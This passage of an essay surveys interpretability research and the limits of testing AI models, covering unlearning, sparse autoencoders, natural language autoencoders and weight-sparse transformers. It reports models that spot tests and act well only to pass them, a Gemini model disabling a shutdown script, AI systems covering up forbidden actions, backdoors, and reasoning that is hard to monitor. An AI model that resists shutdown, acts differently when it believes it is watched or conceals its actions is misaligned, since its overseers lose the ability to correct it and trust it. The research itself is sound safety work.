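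Some behavior may appear only in conditions that are hard to reproduce in a test, such as when nothing in the prompt suggests a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

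If there had been 1,000 test scenarios, the bound would have been 0.3%. That would have been correct for scenarios the model recognized as tests. The 8% isn't necessarily the rate in real use either, because changing a model's activations can alter its behavior in other ways.

### Knowledge that seems to be gone

Most of the unlearning methods in Shone and Dunlap's November 2026 study appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. They examined public models that others had trained to forget material on cyberattacks. They used neurons to investigate how each family of methods lowered the test score and whether the facts remained in the models.

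Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) also reports that standard tests can suggest a model has forgotten something when the information can still be recovered. The researchers found this by changing the questions and using strategic prompts.

If a model fails 10,000 questions, an inspector can use the 3/*n* bound to put a limit on how often it will answer similar ones. But a low average rate is little protection against someone who wants the knowledge, because they won't choose questions at random and can keep trying different approaches until one works. Weights that store the hidden facts might have no effect on any of the failed questions, so they would look idle in a deletion test on those questions.

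An inspector can also look for changes in the weights. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original versions. Some of the fine-tuned models contained planted problems such as backdoors, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behavior. Geneticists similarly narrow their search by comparing a sick child's DNA with the parents' to find new mutations. This method requires the original model, however, and can't reveal a problem that the original already had.

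### Explaining the whole network

Many researchers originally hoped to explain everything a network does. In a 2021 paper quoted by testingthewaters, Nelson Elhage and colleagues compared this to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code. They hoped it would explain current safety problems and perhaps help anticipate those of models not yet built.

A full explanation of a network could in principle cover inputs that nobody has tried, which sampling cannot do. Seeking such an explanation assumes that researchers will come to understand the unexplained part with more work or better tools. Cammarata is optimistic about this, arguing that most neurons already have a recognizable function.

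An inspector, though, could miss a hidden behavior even if only a small part of the network were unexplained. If researchers explained 99% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, about 4,600 would remain. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs, so the remaining 1% could contain a simple hidden behavior. Researchers would also have to explain how the neurons work together and what the attention heads do.

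Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founders, has become much less hopeful about its original goal. He doesn't see a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. In an introduction to an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin writes that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team couldn't rule out near-complete explanation, but wrote that it still felt "far out of reach". They pointed out that interpretability had already helped with safety problems, even with very incomplete explanations.

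Much of their experience came from studying sparse autoencoders for much of 2024. They measured progress by how well an autoencoder copied activations with a given number of active features. A perfect copy would have been very useful, but they considered it unrealistic, and they couldn't say what a smaller but nonzero error meant. They also predicted that classifiers built from a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal.

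The team now judges its methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that resemble the real one. In one study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down while it was solving mathematics problems. The researchers concluded from the model's written reasoning, without needing to examine its activations, that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

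This approach assumes that researchers can leave much of a network unread if their methods work on the right tasks. But a task may differ from the real problem in an important way. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognizes only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Like a test with no failures, success on a proxy task is evidence about inputs similar to those tested.

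One commenter objected that the most important scientific discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their discoveries would lead to. The team had already considered a similar objection in its post, and accepted that undirected exploration might produce the most important insights and that some researchers should work this way. But it expected researchers to do more curiosity-driven work than its value justified, because many of them enjoy it most.

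### Monitoring and investigation at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in December 2026, and some of its reasons were more urgent. According to Lindsey, AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and someone had to find out why. The team also worried that reading a model's written reasoning would become less useful for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

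Investigations partly avoid the problem of rare behavior because they start from an input on which something has already gone wrong. A monitor that runs on every real input doesn't need a sample, but it can report only what it can read.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into ordinary text. It uses two modified copies of a model. The first receives a list of activations from the original model and writes a description of them. The second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction as close as possible.

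This training objective does not require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained the copies on summaries of text and then penalized the writer for drifting too far from that starting point. They also tested the finished descriptions by paraphrasing them or translating them into French. Translation would probably have destroyed a private code, but the reconstructions became only slightly worse.

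The descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. They mentioned that language long before the model used it, as though the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers suspected bad training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

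The team also tested whether editing a description could change what the model did. The model had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions of the description back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time. So these descriptions capture some of what the model uses, but not reliably enough to control it.

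Another use is to detect when a model treats a situation as a test without writing that it does. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who was going to replace it was having an affair. The model didn't blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario". Nobody can directly check a model's beliefs, so the researchers changed the conditions, for example by making scenarios more realistic. As predicted, the descriptions then showed signs of suspicion less often.

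The team examined 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as suspicious if even one description mentioned a test. This makes false alarms more likely. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of ordinary transcripts would count as suspicious. In real coding sessions, two of 50 transcripts (4%) did, and both were conversations about designing tests.

Individual statements in the descriptions are often false. For example, a description of a text about Korean history might name a source that the text doesn't mention. General themes are more reliable than details, and statements that recur on several tokens are more reliable than those that don't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure reliability only for statements about the text itself, not for statements about the model's internal processing.

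The reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations. An inspector who relies on this kind of monitor must assume that signs of danger are in the reconstructed part. The other 20–40% may be unimportant, but its size alone can't establish that. Each autoencoder also covers only one layer, and because the researchers trained it on text like that used in pretraining, it may miss more on unusual inputs.

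### OpenAI's sparse models

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make models with less to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero by the end of training. A zero weight contributes nothing on any input, so an inspector can ignore it without testing it.

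The team then looked for circuits, the parts and connections that perform a particular task. Each of the 20 tasks was a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, the researchers held everything outside the circuit at its average activation and searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with the same loss on its training data. Removing only the parts in a circuit severely harmed performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

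One circuit determines whether a quotation ends with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type forward. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 may be important for other tasks, and understanding this circuit doesn't explain them.

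A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one square bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If the signal is 1 for each opening bracket and 0 for everything else, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and two in 50 tokens give 0.04. The researchers therefore expected the model to make mistakes on long lists, and it did, even with the whole network intact.

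By examining the mechanism, the researchers found a kind of input on which the model would fail. Testing it on a million short lists could have missed this weakness. This is the strongest reason to want explanations as well as tests.

The method may not work for large models. Gao and colleagues fully interpreted only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. They had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and the team thinks they will probably never match the most capable models.

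Developers who train a sparse model assume they can keep the unread part small without giving up abilities they need. To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse one beside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Their results are preliminary, and the translation is approximate. An inspector who studied the sparse model in place of the dense one would have to assume that the translation lost nothing important, just as an inspector who relies on a sparse autoencoder has to assume that its error contains nothing important.
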